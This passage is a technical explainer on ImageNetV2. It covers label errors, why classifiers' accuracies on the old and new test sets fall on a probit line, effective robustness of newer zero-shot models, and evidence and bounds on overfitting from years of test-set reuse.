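The errors are concentrated in some classes. Kisel and colleagues asked an expert to check four classes of the weasel family in the original test set, and found that 68% of the "mink" labels, 44% of the "weasel" labels and 32% of the "polecat" labels were right. Only one of the 50 images labeled "black-footed ferret" showed that species, and most of the others showed domestic ferrets.

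People who correct labels also disagree with each other. About 57% of the original test images had been reviewed by more than one earlier project, and Kisel and colleagues found that only 33% of all the images had the same labels in every project that reviewed them.

There is less evidence for ImageNetV2. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) compares the relabelling by Anzaku et al. with two judges' verdicts. Among the images that both judges could decide, the relabelling implies that 721 had a wrong official label, which is at least 7% of the test set. The judges agreed on only 414 of them. An error rate of 7% or slightly more would be no higher than the original set's and could be lower, as one might expect after the 2019 manual review. But the error rates for the two sets again come from different procedures.

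Volkov and colleagues argue the opposite, that ImageNetV2 and other test sets built on ImageNet's classes have more wrong labels than the original. They looked only at images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2, two models that tend to make different mistakes, gave the same answer. That answer was wrong for 4.7% of these images in the original set and disagreed with the label for 11.2% in ImageNetV2. If the models were equally reliable on both sets, the difference would come from wrong labels, and the group calculates that at least 436 ImageNetV2 images are mislabeled.

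That calculation has two weaknesses. The group judged answers on the original images by the new ReImageNet labels, which count any object in the picture as correct, but judged answers on ImageNetV2 by the one official label for each image. If both models answer "gown" for a wedding picture labelled "picket fence", the answer counts as correct if the picture is in the old set, but as evidence of a wrong label if it is in the new one. The calculation also assumes that models are equally reliable on both sets, which is doubtful because every model in the human comparison did worse on the new images even when reviewers had checked all the labels. So the 436 images probably include many with several correct labels, and some that the two models got wrong.

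ReImageNet also shows that correct labels help some models much more than others. With the corrected labels, GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, gains 5.1 points of accuracy on the original images, while EVA-02, which trained on ImageNet, gains 0.05. Volkov and colleagues attribute the difference to how much a model depends on labelled training data. A network trained on ImageNet can learn its labelling patterns, such as which of several objects the label usually refers to and which ferrets are labelled black-footed, and score points by repeating them. If the new test set follows those patterns less closely, the network would lose points there that a person, or a model trained on other data, never had.

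## Why the models' scores fall on a line

General theory gives no reason to expect the straight line in the 2019 results. The standard bounds limit how much a classifier's accuracy can differ between two distributions, depending on how far apart the distributions are. Under such a bound, one network could lose 2 points on the new images and a similar network could lose 20, but the 64 networks in the 2019 study all lost similar amounts.

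The main explanations all start from the idea that classifiers find the same images hard. They differ in how much they assume beyond that.

### One number for skill, one for difficulty

Recht and colleagues end their paper with a small mathematical model of how such a line could arise. They offer it as an illustration and write that it "should not be seen as the true explanation".

In this model, every image has a difficulty τ, and the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Every classifier has a skill s and labels an image of difficulty τ correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution (the share of the bell curve to the left of a given point). A classifier is right half the time when its skill equals the image's difficulty, 84% of the time when its skill is one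 unit higher, and 16% of the time when it is one unit lower.

To get the classifier's accuracy, one averages this probability over all images. Φ(s − τ) is the probability that a standard normal random number Z is at most s − τ, which is the same as the probability that Z + τ is at most s. For a randomly drawn image, Z + τ is the sum of two independent normal variables, so it is also normal, with mean μ and variance σ² + 1. The accuracy α is therefore

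$$\alpha = P(Z + \tau \le s) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

Applying the inverse function Φ⁻¹ to an accuracy puts it on the probit scale. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. The classifier's probit score on test set k is then

$$a_k = \Phi^{-1}(\alpha_k) = \frac{s - \mu_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2 + 1}}$$

Solving this for s on the old test set (k = 1) and putting the result into the formula for the new one (k = 2) gives

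$$a_2 = u\,a_1 + v, \qquad u = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + 1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2 + 1}}, \qquad v = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2 + 1}}$$

The skill s has dropped out. Every classifier lies on the same line, and only the two test sets determine its slope and offset.

In an invented example, difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 in both test sets, with an average of 0 in the old set and 0.5 in the new one. The slope u is then 1 and the offset v is −0.35.

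| Skill | Accuracy on the old set | Accuracy on the new set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50.0% | 36.2% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 63.8% |
| 2 | 92.1% | 85.6% |

The test set gets harder by the same amount for all three classifiers, but the strongest loses only about half as many percentage points as the other two. When a classifier's accuracy is near 100%, most images are so easy for it that making them slightly harder causes few new errors.

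### The 2019 scores on the probit scale

Two models' scores are enough to determine the line for ImageNetV2. AlexNet's accuracies of 56.5% on the original ImageNet and 44.0% on ImageNetV2 become 0.164 and −0.151 on the probit scale, and PNASNet's 82.9% and 72.2% become 0.950 and 0.589. The line through these two points has a slope of 0.94 and an offset of about −0.305.

ResNet-50 scored 76.1% on the original images, so its predicted accuracy on the new images is Φ(0.94 × 0.71 − 0.305) ≈ Φ(0.36), or about 64%. Its measured accuracy was 63.3%. The three Fisher vector models are a harder test, because they score far below the two networks that define the line and work quite differently from those networks. The table compares the probit line with the straight line that Recht and colleagues fitted to the networks' plain accuracies.

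| Model | Original (%) | ImageNetV2, measured (%) | Probit line (%) | Straight line (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 63.3 | 64.1 | 64.3 |
| Fisher vectors, largest | 35.1 | 24.1 | 25.3 | 18.8 |
| Fisher vectors, middle | 28.3 | 19.2 | 19.9 | 11.2 |
| Fisher vectors, smallest | 21.2 | 15.0 | 14.5 | 3.3 |

The probit line predicts the Fisher vector models' scores to within 1.2 points, even though the two networks used to draw it have scores far from theirs. The straight line is off by 5 to 12 points.

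The same scores give a line with a slope of 1.11 when accuracy is plotted in percentage points and 0.94 when it is plotted on the probit scale. A rise of 0.1 on the probit scale adds 4 percentage points at 50% accuracy but only 2.5 at 83%. The good networks score closer to 50% on the new test set, so the same gain in skill adds more points there.

The probit line becomes a curve when converted back to percentages. The curve gets steeper as accuracy rises, with a slope of about 0.94 near AlexNet, 1.13 near ResNet-50 and 1.24 near PNASNet. The straight line therefore runs slightly too low at both ends of the networks' range and slightly too high in the middle.

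Recht and colleagues don't report values for u and v, but they plot all 67 models on the probit scale, where a single line fits them closely over a range of about 60 points. The line through the two extreme models, the smallest Fisher vector model and PNASNet, has a slope of 0.93. The slope between VGG-11 (69.0% on the old images and 55.8% on the new ones) and PNASNet is 0.97, which is indistinguishable from 1 given the error in the scores. Models gain more than one percentage point on the new images for each point gained on the old ones, but this pattern doesn't hold on the probit scale, where the line fits best. The slope above 1 in percentage points is therefore weaker evidence that newer models are more robust.

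In the difficulty model, a slope below 1 means that difficulty varies more in the new test set than in the old one. If the old difficulties had a standard deviation of 1, the new ones would have a standard deviation of 1.12 and an average 0.46 higher. The scores can't determine the old standard deviation, because any other value would give the same line. The higher average and wider spread would fit the bias that Engstrom and colleagues found in how the 2019 team matched votes. That bias mixed some unfiltered Flickr pictures into the new test set, which would plausibly make it harder on average and more varied in difficulty.

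The least realistic assumption is that an image is equally difficult for every classifier. It clearly fails for people, who find different images hard than the models do and would need their own set of difficulties. A single set seems to fit all 67 models, at least approximately.

### Models that make the same mistakes

In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) explain the line without using normal distributions or skill numbers. They prove that scores must lie near a line if the models make similar mistakes and the two test distributions are not too different.

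Their assumption about mistakes is that when one model is more accurate than another, there are few images that the weaker model gets right and the stronger one gets wrong. They call the share of such images the dominance probability. If it is zero for every pair of models, the models are "ordered", meaning each one gets right everything the weaker ones do, plus some more.

The assumption about the distributions concerns triples of models. On any image, each of three models is right or wrong, which gives eight possible outcomes. Mania and Sra leave out "all right" and "all wrong", because a change in how often these occur moves all three scores up or down together. For each of the other six outcomes, they require that its probability on the new distribution, q, stays close to its probability on the old one, p:

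$$(1 - \delta_1)\,p - \nu_1 \;\le\; q \;\le\; (1 + \delta_2)\,p + \nu_2$$

So q may differ from p by a limited factor in either direction, plus a small fixed allowance for rare outcomes. This is much weaker than requiring the distributions to be similar overall, since it only concerns the images on which the models disagree.

Suppose three ordered models, A, B and C, score 60%, 70% and 80% on the old test set. B correctly classifies 10% of the test set that A gets wrong, and C correctly classifies another 10% that both A and B get wrong. Suppose also that δ₁ is 0.31, δ₂ is 0.38 and the fixed allowances are zero. Each of these two groups of images then makes up between 6.9% and 13.8% of the new distribution. In the worst case, B scores 13.8 points higher than A, and C scores only 6.9 points higher than B. A straight line from A to C would put B 10.35 points above A, so B lies 3.45 points above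 the line.

The general result for ordered models includes the fixed allowances and lets the steps in accuracy be unequal. With measured allowances of 0.5 and 0.8 points, B can be at most 5.5 points off the line. Moving the line halfway towards B puts all three models within 2.7 points of it.

Neither assumption is enough on its own. Mania and Sra give an example in which the models are ordered but the distributions differ too much. Three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on one distribution and 50%, 90% and 90% on the other, which puts the middle model 20 points off the line. In another example, the distributions satisfy the closeness condition with the values measured for ImageNetV2, but the models make their mistakes independently of each other. Their scores change from 60%, 70% and 80% to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, so the middle model becomes the worst and is 16 points off the line.

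Mania and Sra tested whether real classifiers satisfy the assumptions, using the predictions of 66 of the 67 models from the 2019 study and leaving out one Fisher vector model. The dominance probability was below 9% for every pair of models and below 5% for 76% of pairs, and it was smaller for pairs whose accuracies were further apart. An earlier study had found that any two ImageNet models are both right or both wrong about 25 percentage points more often than they would be if their mistakes were independent. For example, two networks with 76% accuracy and independent mistakes would both be right or both be wrong on 63.5% of images.

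To test the closeness condition, they checked all 274,560 outcomes that the 66 models produce in groups of three. All of them satisfy the condition with the values above. For 95% of them, a narrower band also holds, in which an outcome does not become much rarer (δ₁ = 0) and its probability grows by at most a quarter of its original value plus half a percentage point.

Real models are only roughly ordered, so Mania and Sra also computed the worst case numerically for models with a dominance probability of up to 5%. The three models scoring 60%, 70% and 80% must then lie within 4.2 points of some line, or within 2.3 points if the narrower band holds. The actual scores are closer to a line than that. A straight line through the plain accuracies of the 66 models misses none by more than 4.4 points and has an R² of 0.988 (R² is the share of the variation in the new scores that the line accounts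 for, and 1 is a perfect fit). On the probit scale, R² is 0.998 and the largest miss is 1 point.

Their theorem isn't specific to the probit scale. They suggest that the excellent fit on that scale may be a lucky consequence of the models lying near the limits set by the bounds, and they show that a line made of two straight pieces fits the untransformed accuracies almost as well, with an R² of 0.997.

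This explanation needs fewer assumptions than the difficulty model, and it comes with measurements. But the closeness condition can only be checked once the models have been run on both test sets, so it can't tell anyone in advance whether a new test set will produce a line. It also leaves open why the models make similar mistakes. Mania and Sra ask whether the cause is the training data, the kind of model or something else. (The same similarity may also protect a test set against overfitting, a point that belongs with the evidence on reuse.)

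### Where the line holds and where it breaks

ImageNetV2 is one of the cleanest cases, with an R² of 0.996 on the probit scale across the 219 ImageNet-trained models that Miller and colleagues tested. To see what moves a model along the line, they used CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes, and a later replication of its test set. They changed the size and settings of the models, tested networks after each pass through the training data, and trained on random samples of between 1% and 80% of the images. All of these changes moved the models along the line. Older methods also fell on it, including nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by looking up the most similar training pictures.

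In the difficulty model, training longer or on more pictures of the same kind changes only a classifier's skill. It's less obvious why the same pictures should be hard for both a network and a nearest-neighbour search, but the result suggests that the cause lies more in the data than in the design of the networks.

The models' scores do not fall on a line for Camelyon17, a collection of breast cancer tissue images from several hospitals. The task is to classify small patches of tissue by whether they contain a tumour. The new test set comes from a hospital that contributed no training images, and hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Miller and colleagues trained many models and found that those with 95% accuracy on patches from the training hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% on patches from the new one.

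Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the scatter. Artificially varying the training images, for example by cropping them or changing their colours, reduced it a good deal. Miller and colleagues suspect that patches from the same slide or hospital are so similar that the test set effectively contains far fewer examples than its size suggests. Whatever the cause, a single skill number can't describe these models, because models that do equally well on data like their training data differ by up to 45 points on data from other sources.

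Miller and colleagues also propose a theory of when to expect a line. In their model, the examples of two classes form two round clouds in a space with many dimensions. A new test set moves the centres of the clouds in a random direction and makes them wider or narrower. They prove that, for any linear classifier trained without knowledge of that direction, the probit score on the new set is close to a fixed multiple of the score on the old one. The approximation improves as the number of dimensions grows.

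The theory also predicts that the line should disappear if the shape of the clouds changes. Adding random noise to every pixel changes the shape, since real pictures vary much more in some directions than in others. On CIFAR-10 with this noise, R² was only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues shaped the noise to vary in the same directions as the pictures, R² rose to 0.93. This is good evidence that the theory is at least partly right, but it fits ImageNetV2 less well. The theory's line always passes through 50% on both axes, so a model that scores above 50% on one test set must also do so on the other, but AlexNet scored 56.5% on the original test set and 44.0% on ImageNetV2.

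The relation can also be regular but curved. *Accuracy on the Curve (2023)* reports that it stays curved even on the probit scale when the data contain spurious correlations, features that happen to accompany a class without being part of it, such as a typical background. Without such features, the same kind of comparison gives a line.

### Measuring distance from the line

If nearly all models lie on a line, a model's score on the new images mostly reflects its score on the old ones. A training method that improves both has not necessarily made the model any better at coping with the change of test set. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model with the line. They define effective robustness as

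$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies of model f on the old and new test sets, and β(x) is the expected accuracy on the new set for an ordinary model with accuracy x on the old one. They estimated β by fitting a line to the accuracies of 78 standard models trained only on ImageNet, using a logit scale, which stretches high and low accuracies much as the probit scale does.

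Their example compares a model that scores 80% on the old set and 75% on the new one with a model that scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores higher on the new set, but it loses 14 points, while the first loses 5. On the probit line for ImageNetV2 worked out above, a model that scores 80% on the old set should score 68.7% on the new one, and a 90% model should score 81.6%, so the two models' effective robustness would be 6.3 and −5.6 points.

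A model can also move above the line while losing accuracy on both test sets. Suppose a change in training lowers a model's old score from 80% to 70% and its new score from 68.7% to 62%. On the line, a model with an old score of 70% has a new score of 57.5%, so the changed model is 4.5 points above it. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the new score after the change minus the new score before it, which is −6.7 points in this example. A useful method should raise both the new score and its distance above the line.

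"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 models, 86 of which used methods meant to increase robustness, such as training on deliberately altered images. On ImageNetV2, almost the only models above the line were some trained on much more data. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had the highest effective robustness, meaning distance above the line, at 2.1 points. A network trained on a billion Instagram images reached 1.5, and one trained with Google's private collection of 300 million images reached 1.1. Extra data did not always put a model above the line, since a different network trained on the same Google collection was slightly below it, at −0.2.

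### The models of 2025 and 2026

CLIP was the first model whose scores were clearly off the line. OpenAI released it in early 2021, having trained it on 400 million captioned images from the web. Mania and Sra, who revised their paper just after CLIP's release, called it the only model with improved robustness on ImageNetV2 and guessed that it makes different mistakes from earlier models.

CLIP and its successors consist of two networks, one for images and one for text, which learn to give matching outputs for an image and its caption. To classify a photograph, the model compares it with a short text for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and picks the closest match. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled ImageNet images.

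Such models are now common. *Perception Encoder (2025)*, which describes a model trained on 5.4 billion images with text, lists scores for many of them. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more recent group in *IronViT*, using the same procedure for every model. The table shows a selection of these scores, along with ResNet-50 for comparison and the DINOv3 scores mentioned earlier. The last two columns compare the measured scores with the probit line through AlexNet and PNASNet.

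| Model | Original (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | Drop (points) | Probit line (%) | Above the line (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 63.3 | 12.8 | 64.1 | −0.8 |
| SigLIP-B/16 | 76.2 | 69.5 | 6.7 | 64.3 | 5.2 |
| SigLIP2-B/16 | 78.2 | 71.4 | 6.8 | 66.6 | 4.8 |
| IronViT-Hybrid | 82.9 | 76.2 | 6.7 | 72.2 | 4.0 |
| PE-Core-L | 83.6 | 77.9 | 5.7 | 73.0 | 4.9 |
| SigLIP2-g-opt | 85.0 | 79.8 | 5.2 | 74.9 | 4.9 |
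| PE-Core-G | 85.4 | 80.2 | 5.2 | 75.4 | 4.8 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 7.0 | 79.4 | 2.0 |

All the newer models lie above the 2019 line. Every one except DINOv3 is a zero-shot model, and the zero-shot models are 4 to 5 points above the line, about twice as far as the best model of 2020. They lose 5 to 7 points on the new images, roughly half what the 2019 networks lost.

Some pairs of models show this without a fitted line. SigLIP-B/16 and ResNet-50 score within 0.1 points of each other on the original images, but SigLIP-B/16 scores 6.2 points higher on the new ones. IronViT-Hybrid ties with PNASNet, the best model of the 2019 study, on the original images and beats it by 4 points on ImageNetV2. From PNASNet to PE-Core-G, accuracy rose by 8 points on the new images but only 2.5 on the original ones, so most of that progress isn't visible in the original test scores.

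The choice of line matters little for the zero-shot models, which are 4.4 to 5.7 points above the straight line of 2019. It matters more for DINOv3, which is 3.5 points above the straight line but only 2 points above the probit line. DINOv3's score on the original test set is well beyond the range of the 2019 models, and neither line has been tested that far out.

*Quality Not Quantity (2022)* offers a theoretical reason why models trained on web data would leave the line. It studies a simplified problem with two classes and proves that, on the probit scale, a model's accuracy on a test set is the product of two factors. The first measures how well the test set matches the training data. The second depends on the number of training examples and the training method, and is the same for both test sets. Dividing one probit score by the other cancels the second factor, so the slope depends only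 on the test sets and the training data. Each source of training data therefore has its own line, shared by all models trained on data from that source.

The scores in the table roughly follow this pattern. On the probit scale, a line through SigLIP-B/16 and PE-Core-G has a slope of 0.99 and an offset of −0.20, and the other zero-shot models in the table lie within about a point of it. The zero-shot models seem to form a second line above the first. DINOv3 falls between the two lines. It learned from images without captions, so it can't do zero-shot classification and needs a final classifier trained on ImageNet labels.

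Miller and colleagues had seen something similar on CIFAR-10. Models trained on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10 stayed on the usual line. Models of the same kind with no training on CIFAR-10 left the line. They still lost accuracy on the new test set, but less. Miller and colleagues conclude that part of the usual drop comes from training on data that resemble the old test set more than the new one, and that the rest occurs because the new pictures are harder for current methods.

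The same reasoning probably applies to ImageNetV2. Zero-shot models have had much less opportunity than networks trained on ImageNet to learn its labelling habits, which could explain why they score 4 to 5 points above the line. They still lose 5 to 7 points, and habits learned from ImageNet's training images are unlikely to explain that loss. More likely causes are the photographs, which seem harder judging by the annotators' votes, and the single-label scoring used for all of these figures.

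This interpretation has some gaps. Web-scale training sets may contain copies of the ImageNetV2 photographs, which have been public since 2019, although they may equally contain the original ImageNet test photographs. The zero-shot models are also less independent of ImageNet than they seem, because their developers compare designs by ImageNet accuracy. *Perception Encoder* reports accuracy on both test sets in such comparisons. For example, adding video to the training data raised accuracy on both by 0.3 to 0.5 points.

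## Did years of reuse overfit the test set?

The annotators' votes explain most of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2, but the correction by Engstrom and colleagues leaves 3.6 ± 1.5 points unexplained. Adaptive overfitting could be part of that remainder, because researchers had chosen models by their scores on the same 50,000 images for years. In theory, this can inflate scores by much more than 3.6 points, but most of the evidence suggests that it inflated them by less.

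### Models that nobody tuned on the test set

Suppose someone finished a classifier before the test images existed. Its score can differ from its population accuracy only through luck in which images ended up in the test set. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits this luck: the probability that a score on n images is off by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). With k classifiers, the probability that at least one score is off by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this probability to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

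$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With at least 95% probability, accuracy measured on 50,000 test images is within 0.6 points of true accuracy for one classifier, and within 1.3 points for every one of a million classifiers, if they were chosen without using the test set. The margin grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of classifiers. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) builds on this bound to study how AI research agents reuse test data.

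The limit holds for all k scores at once, so it also covers a team that tests k finished classifiers and reports the best, but not one that uses those scores to design another classifier.

### When scores guide the next model

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes the usual way of working as a closed feedback loop between the practitioner and the test set. A simple attack on a hypothetical test set shows what such a loop can do. The set has 50,000 images in two classes, labeled by coin flips, so no classifier can be right more than half the time on new images. The attacker sees only scores, not the labels.

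1. Submit a random list of 50,000 labels. Its score will typically miss 50% by about 0.2 points.
2. If the list scored below 50%, reverse every label in it, which puts it above 50% by the same amount.
3. Repeat this until there are 1,000 lists. They now score about 50.2% on average.
4. For each image, take the majority vote of the 1,000 lists and submit the result.

On a typical image, about 502 of the 1,000 votes are right, give or take 16. That small edge makes the majority right on about 54.5% of the test images, but the attacker would still be guessing on fresh images. The best single list of the 1,000 would have scored only about 50.7%, so nearly all of the inflation comes from the last step, using the scores to build a new classifier.

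Each list's edge is proportional to 1/√n. The combined edge in votes grows in proportion to k, while the random scatter grows only with √k. The inflation is therefore roughly proportional to √(k/n), so quadrupling the number of queries roughly doubles the inflation. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt published an attack of this kind in 2015.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives a counting argument for why no attack can do much worse. A score on n images can take n + 1 values. A researcher who follows a fixed strategy always submits the same first model, but the second depends on the first score, so it can be any of up to n + 1 models. By round k there are up to (n + 1)^(k−1) possible models. The bound for fixed models still works if it covers all of them, but the logarithm of their number grows in proportion to k.

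The table gives the possible inflation in accuracy, in percentage points, for a test set of 50,000 images. The last column is the limit from the counting argument, and the attack is the one on coin-flip labels.

| Models tested | Limit if fixed in advance | Inflation from the attack | Limit if scores guide the choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 33 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 14 | none |

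Organisers can protect a test set by adding noise to the scores. In the reusable holdout, which Hardt described in 2015, analysts reach the test set only through a differentially private algorithm, whose answers hardly depend on any single test example. For k queries on n test examples, this lowers the worst-case overfitting from about √(k/n) to about k^(1/4)/√n. With 10,000 queries on 50,000 images, it falls from 45 percentage points to 4.5, ignoring constants. ImageNet's validation labels are public, so its users never had this protection.

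### The missing diminishing returns

The worst case shows only what a determined attacker could do, so Recht and colleagues tested for overfitting from ordinary research by looking for diminishing returns. If the scores of later, more heavily tuned networks were more inflated by overfitting, part of each gain on the old images would be missing on the new ones. The line relating new accuracy to old would then have a slope below 1, but the measured slope was 1.11.

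PNASNet, the best network, leads VGG-11, one of the weaker ones, by 13.9 points on the old images. If reuse of the test set had inflated that lead by 5 points, PNASNet would lead by about 10 points on the new images, allowing for the new images being harder. It actually leads by 16.4 points, so reuse can't have inflated its lead by that much.

Smaller amounts of overfitting are harder to exclude, partly because the slope would be above 1 even without any. Harder images push scores closer to 50%, which by itself widens the gaps between models in percentage points. If ImageNetV2 is harder by the same amount for every network on the probit scale, and VGG-11's two scores determine that amount, PNASNet should score 72.6% on the new images. It scored 72.2%. The 0.4-point shortfall is in the direction expected from overfitting, but it is smaller than the sampling error of either network's score.

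Correcting for the selection bias in the new test set lowers the slope to about 1.01. That still shows no diminishing returns, but gains on the new images are no longer noticeably larger than on the old ones. If the true slope is at the bottom of its interval, 0.92, gains on the new images are 8% smaller than on the old ones. That would cut PNASNet's lead over VGG-11 by 1.1 points and its lead over AlexNet by 2.1 points. So the corrected data can't rule out that the scores of the best networks of 2018 were inflated by a point or two more than those of older networks.

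### Inflation that all models share

Recht and colleagues concede that their test can't detect inflation of roughly the same size in every model. If each network scored 2 points too high on the old images, the line would shift sideways, but its slope and the ranking of the models would stay the same. This could happen if researchers settled early on a training recipe partly because it suited these 50,000 images by chance, and everyone else then copied it.

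Fregonara and colleagues found the same pattern of inflation in a controlled experiment. They took eight network designs and, 30 times for each design, randomly divided the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10 into training, validation and test sets. On every split they trained 30 networks with different hyperparameters, then compared the network with the best validation score to the one with the best test score. The difference between the two networks' test scores is the inflation from tuning on the test set.

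| Benchmark | Inflation for the eight designs (points) | Runs in which both rules gave the same test score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.08 to 0.18 | 48% |
| MNIST-1D (simple artificial signals) | 0.72 to 1.56 | 41% |
| MRPC (spotting paraphrases) | 0.99 to 1.58 | 13% |

When the two scores were the same, the two rules had almost always picked the same network, so tuning on the test set gained nothing. On a given benchmark, every design's score was inflated by a similar amount. Across the study's five benchmarks, only two pairs of neighbouring designs swapped places in the ranking, one on MRPC and another on CoLA, a test of grammar. The slopes were between 0.91 and 1.02, so a test for diminishing returns would have found little or nothing.

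For large image benchmarks, inflation of 0.2 points is tiny compared with a 12-point drop in accuracy. The two benchmarks with more inflation also had much less test data. But each figure covers only one random search over 30 settings. Fregonara and colleagues note that they didn't measure the overfitting that builds up when many groups reuse a test set for years, and that search methods that learn from earlier results could overfit more.

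For ImageNet itself, the best evidence against a large shared inflation is a 2019 cross-validation experiment in which ResNet-50 did no better on the original test images than on held-out training images. The 3.6 points left after the vote correction are also a rough upper limit on the inflation, because they include every other remaining cause as well. Recht and colleagues think a firm answer would probably require new test images from exactly the old distribution.

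### Reacting only to new records

If reuse did little harm, perhaps researchers stayed far from the worst case by mostly ignoring scores that didn't beat the record. Blum and Hardt's 2015 paper introduced the Ladder, a method for competition leaderboards based on this principle. It publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise leaves the old best in place.

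The Ladder would defeat the coin-flip attack. Of 1,000 random lists, only seven or eight would set a new record even if no margin were required, so the attacker would learn almost nothing about the rest. In general, the Ladder's error grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of submissions, and it shrinks as 1/n^(1/3), where n is the size of the test set. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved this rate to 1/n^0.4 by adding randomness.

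Bertran and colleagues analyse a version that answers each submission with a single bit, "improved" or "not improved". With 50 submissions and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible histories, so the last record holder can be treated, as before, as one of 14 million fixed models. On 50,000 images its score can be off by up to 1.5 points, compared with 7.3 points when all 50 submissions receive full scores.

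Blum and Hardt suggested that the research community follows the Ladder without meaning to, because researchers mainly react to convincing improvements on the previous best. That is plausible but hard to check, since researchers see the full scores, including those of failed variants. The guarantee also weakens over a long history. For a community that makes 10,000 submissions and improves the record 50 times (invented numbers), the same calculation gives a limit of 5.6 points, which is too loose to rule out overfitting as the cause of the 3.6 points left over for ImageNetV2.

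Experiments with AI research agents give some indirect support. Bertran and colleagues had agents running on Claude develop models for eight tasks, including ImageNet classification. In some runs the agents saw exact validation scores, and in others they saw only the Ladder's single bit. The agents with one bit did as well or slightly better on held-out data for all eight tasks, so exact scores evidently weren't needed to find good models. On the five classification tasks, validation and held-out accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points.

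### Few models and similar models

Recht and colleagues suggest another reason, that researchers choose from a limited class of models. A neural network can in principle produce almost any list of labels, but researchers train networks with much the same procedure on the same training images and discard any that fit those images badly, which rules out most lists. Overfitting depends on how many different models this process can produce.

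Bertran and colleagues tried to measure how much information it takes to specify such a model. One agent found a good model using the validation scores, and another summarised the strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A fresh agent then had to rebuild the model from this summary and the training data, without access to the validation set. In 38 of 41 cases, its result was within 5% of the original or better. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

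They also provoked overfitting on purpose to check that the method would detect it. They gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. The fresh agents, this time with notes of up to 128 tokens, failed to reproduce any of those 38 results. The agents also failed on 6 of the other 64.

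A short description limits overfitting because the number of possible short descriptions is limited. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the formal limit for a 32-token description is an error of about 6 points on 50,000 images. The true limit is probably much lower, because real descriptions use a small part of the possible combinations ("12 layers", a familiar optimiser, a batch size), but nobody has a good way to calculate it. The approach also assumes that the language model didn't see the validation data during training.

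Even models with different designs may behave alike on the test set. Mania and colleagues compared the predictions of 66 of the models from the 2019 study. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. All 66 models were right on the same 27.8% of the images and wrong on the same 4.7%.

When models make similar predictions, testing many of them creates fewer chances for one to get a misleading score by luck. If a test set happens to contain unusually easy photos of whippets, and all the models find the same photos easy, every score rises by about the same amount. Testing one more similar model adds little risk that its score will be far off when the others aren't, and testing an identical model adds none.

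Mania and colleagues calculated how many models one can test on 50,000 images with a 95% chance that every score is within 1 percentage point of the true accuracy. They assumed an accuracy of 75.6%, the average of their 66 models.

| Assumption | Models that can be tested |
| --- | --- |
| No use of similarity | 257,397 |
| Every pair agrees on at least 85% of images | about 4 times as many |
| Some images are easy for all models, and mistakes on the rest are independent | about 100 million |

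The last assumption isn't quite true, because real models also make some of the same mistakes on the harder images. Mania and colleagues think this probably makes the true number even larger.

All of these numbers are for models fixed in advance. If researchers choose models in response to scores, the calculation has to include every model they might have built, and that count multiplies at each round, so it can soon exceed 100 million. Mania and colleagues prove that similarity between models can help here too. In a favourable case, the error grows with the fourth root of the number of queries instead of the square root. But this requires a small set of models that resembles everything the researchers might have tried, which is hard to check because nobody can observe the models they didn't build.

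The analysis included one adaptive process, an automated search for network designs on CIFAR-10. The 20 designs that the search rated highest agreed on 97.6% of images on average. That level of agreement allows 12 times as many tests as the standard calculation does. Twenty random designs from the same search were almost as similar, at 97.5%. More accurate models have less room to disagree, so a test set may become harder to overfit as models improve.

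### A thousand classes

The coin-flip attack works well because there are only two classes, so if a random label is wrong, the attacker knows the right one. With 1,000 classes, a wrong guess rules out only one of them, and a random list scores about 0.1%. Scores of random lists also vary much less, by about 0.014 points on 50,000 images instead of 0.22, so the attacker gains less by selecting lists that scored well by chance.

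In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt prove limits on how much accuracy an attack can gain by querying a test set of n examples k times. With m classes, one of their attacks gains about √(k/(m²n)), ignoring constants, which is only 0.03 points for 5,200 queries on ImageNet. For the first 50 or so queries on ImageNet, no attack can gain more than about √(k/(mn)), up to a logarithmic factor. After that, the limit is about k/n, again up to a logarithmic factor. Their attack that comes close to k/n needs an impractical amount of computation.

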